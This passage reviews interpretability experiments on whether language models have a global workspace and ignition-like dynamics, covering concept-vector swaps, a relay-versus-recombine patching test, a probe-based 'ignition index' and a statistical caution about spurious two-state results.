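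The success rate stayed near zero in the early layers and rose sharply in the layers that Huang and Wang estimated to be the workspace. It rose much less when they replaced the photographs with plain grey images, so the model wasn't just guessing from the wording. But the requested name was also the answer, so we would expect it to become prominent shortly before the model said it. A single example with a blue cup and a yellow book is stronger evidence, because asking about the object on the left made "blue" more prominent as well as "cup", although the question didn't ask for a colour.

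Huang and Wang also changed the country in the model's representation of a flag. When they swapped only the vectors for the names "Canada" and "Australia", the model misidentified the Canadian flag but still gave the capital as Ottawa. When they replaced the content along 25 vectors for each country, it answered Canberra. The vectors for Canada included "Canadian" and "maple", and neither country's set included the names of capitals. Across 50 flags, even five vectors chosen this way redirected nearly all the answers about capitals, while vectors for about eight forms of each country's name redirected fewer than half.

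This supports the suspicion of Butlin and his co-authors that a single token represents a concept poorly. It may also explain why some of Anthropic's swaps failed, since swapping single words would leave much of the original concept in place. Huang and Wang found similar functions in models of several families and sizes, but the supposed workspace was organised differently. That fits the other evidence, which suggests that the functions are fairly general but the neat arrangement of layers may not be.

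### Relay or recombine?

Finding that information passes through a workspace doesn't show what the rest of the network does with it. He and Wu (2026) designed a test for this in *Does the Workspace Do the Work?* In a hypothetical network, one module stores who holds each object and another stores where each person is. In the first input, Jeff has the football and is in the room, while Bill is in the hospital. When asked where the football is, the network correctly answers "room".

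The first module might have sent the name "Jeff", which the second then looked up in its own records. This is recombination, the kind of use that global workspace theory describes. Or the message might already have contained "room", and the second module just passed it on. In both cases, the network would give the same answer and would fail if the researchers cut the connection.

He and Wu therefore take the message from a second input, in which Bill has the football and is in the kitchen, and paste it into the first:

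| What the second module does | Answer |
|---|---|
| Ignores the new message | Room |
| Relays the answer from the second input | Kitchen |
| Looks up Bill in its own records | Hospital |

The test depends on Bill being in different places in the two inputs. If he were in the hospital in both, relaying and recombining would give the same answer, which is a weakness of many ordinary patching experiments.

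He and Wu first tried the test on networks they had built to relay or to recombine, and it classified all 4,096 cases correctly. They then applied it to four small language models with 6.9 million parameters each, whose modules could communicate only through a workspace. The models gave the "hospital" type of answer in 97.2% of 2,048 cases with the pasted message and in 0.4% without it. When they restored the second module's original lookup but left the pasted message in place, the original output returned in all but one case, which shows that the message worked by changing which record the module looked up.

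A built-in workspace doesn't guarantee this result. In two other models with the same design, different training data were enough to make one relay information and the other recombine it, although both answered almost every question correctly and failed without the workspace. In another pair, one module could read all the records, and the models barely used the broadcast. Blocking the broadcast left 2,017 of 2,048 answers correct.

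Ablation can also err in the opposite direction, by missing a workspace that a model uses. He and Wu gave two models a second route between the modules. When they shut off the workspace, one model lost only 22 of 512 answers and the other lost 6. Yet pasting in a message still changed 76 of the first model's answers and 134 of the second's to the ones that recombination predicts, so both models were using the workspace even though they could manage without it.

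The 97% is therefore good evidence about small models whose design forced the modules to communicate, but it is little evidence about Claude. He and Wu tested only one ordinary pretrained model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, at a point where it writes a name and later looks that name up in a table of codes. Pasting in the representation there raised the number of predicted answers from 12 to 71 out of 128. They name workspace-like representations in large models as the next target but have not tested the J-space.

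Some of Anthropic's swaps come close to this test. In the arithmetic problem, the effect of the number 63 depended on which step it replaced, so the later layers must have combined it with the remaining steps. But this is a single problem. Swaps such as "spider" to "ant" are more ambiguous, because the new vector might already carry a trace of the answer. A version of the football test would show whether the later layers work out the answer or the vector already carries a trace of it, if the text itself supplied the facts to look up.

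### Has anyone measured ignition?

In the brain, ignition is a claim about the strength of a stimulus. As a faint sound gets louder, the early response should grow smoothly, while the later response should jump once the sound crosses a threshold. Rahbar (2026), in *The Ignition Index*, measured something else in language models, despite the name. He trained linear probes to read grammatical and other information from each layer, and fitted an S-shaped curve to their accuracy:

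accuracy at layer ℓ = low + (high − low)/(1 + e^(−β(ℓ − ℓ₀)))

Here ℓ₀ is the layer at the middle of the rise, and β is the index, which is high when the information becomes readable over very few layers. Rahbar varied the strength of the input by masking some of its words, but calculated a separate β at each strength. A high β therefore shows that a change is abrupt across layers, not that it is abrupt as the input gets stronger. For example, if a plural noun is identified mostly in one layer, β will be high even if a half-masked sentence produces a half-strength representation.

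Across 12 models, ordinary transformers had an average index of 130.0, compared with 68.7 for Mamba models, which have no attention. With shuffled labels, the average for 11 of the models fell from 113.1 to 11.8, so the index depends on real information in the text. But 23% of the fits hit the maximum allowed value of 300, many of them on heavily masked inputs that the probes could barely decode. Without those fits, transformers still had a higher average than Mamba models, 77.2 compared with 36.4.

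The individual values of β are hard to interpret. By Rahbar's formula, most of the rise takes place over a width of 4.39/β. When β is 130, that width is less than one layer of a 24-layer model, whether we measure depth in layers or as a fraction of the total. One measurement per layer is too few to distinguish such a curve from a single step.

Three of Rahbar's four hypotheses failed in the form he had stated beforehand. Larger models did not consistently have higher indices, and stronger inputs did not consistently produce them. The prediction about stronger inputs was the closest to ignition in the brain. He suggests that attention explains the gap between transformers and Mamba, but the two designs differ in many other ways. The study also didn't use the J-lens, and a probe shows only that information is readable, not whether it enters a workspace suddenly.

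Even the right kind of experiment could give misleading results. One established test presents the same faint sound many times and checks whether the responses fall into two groups, which would suggest that the brain either ignites or doesn't. In *A Cross-Entropy Audit (CEA) for Consciousness Tests*, van Rooyen (2026) points out that a trained language model responds identically to identical input. The variation therefore has to come from using different texts, which may have different thresholds.

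Smooth responses can look like two separate states when concepts have different thresholds. Suppose a model's recognition of each concept grows smoothly with the number of clues in a text, but half the concepts need about two clues and the other half about eight. With five clues, the first half will be near full strength and the second half near zero. In van Rooyen's simulations of smoothly varying responses, the statistical models from the human test, applied unchanged, wrongly detected two states in 989 of 12,000 datasets. With the widest spread of thresholds, they did so in 651 of 1,000. An adapted version made no such errors and detected 599 of 600 true two-state datasets, though its uncertainty estimates still need correcting. He has not yet published a confirmatory result from a real language model.

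The same problem could affect part of Anthropic's evidence. In the experiment that mixed two countries, the most ambiguous mixtures split into two groups across sentences, which could happen just because the sentences have different thresholds. The abrupt switch as the mixture changed is better evidence, especially if it occurs within individual sentences.

Dehaene and Naccache proposed a more direct experiment, in which researchers show a model an image at gradually increasing contrast. If ignition occurs, the early layers should respond more strongly as contrast rises, while the J-space representation of the object should appear suddenly at some threshold. Huang and Wang's lens can already read objects from images, but their main control compared intact photographs with blank grey ones and did not test the contrasts in between.
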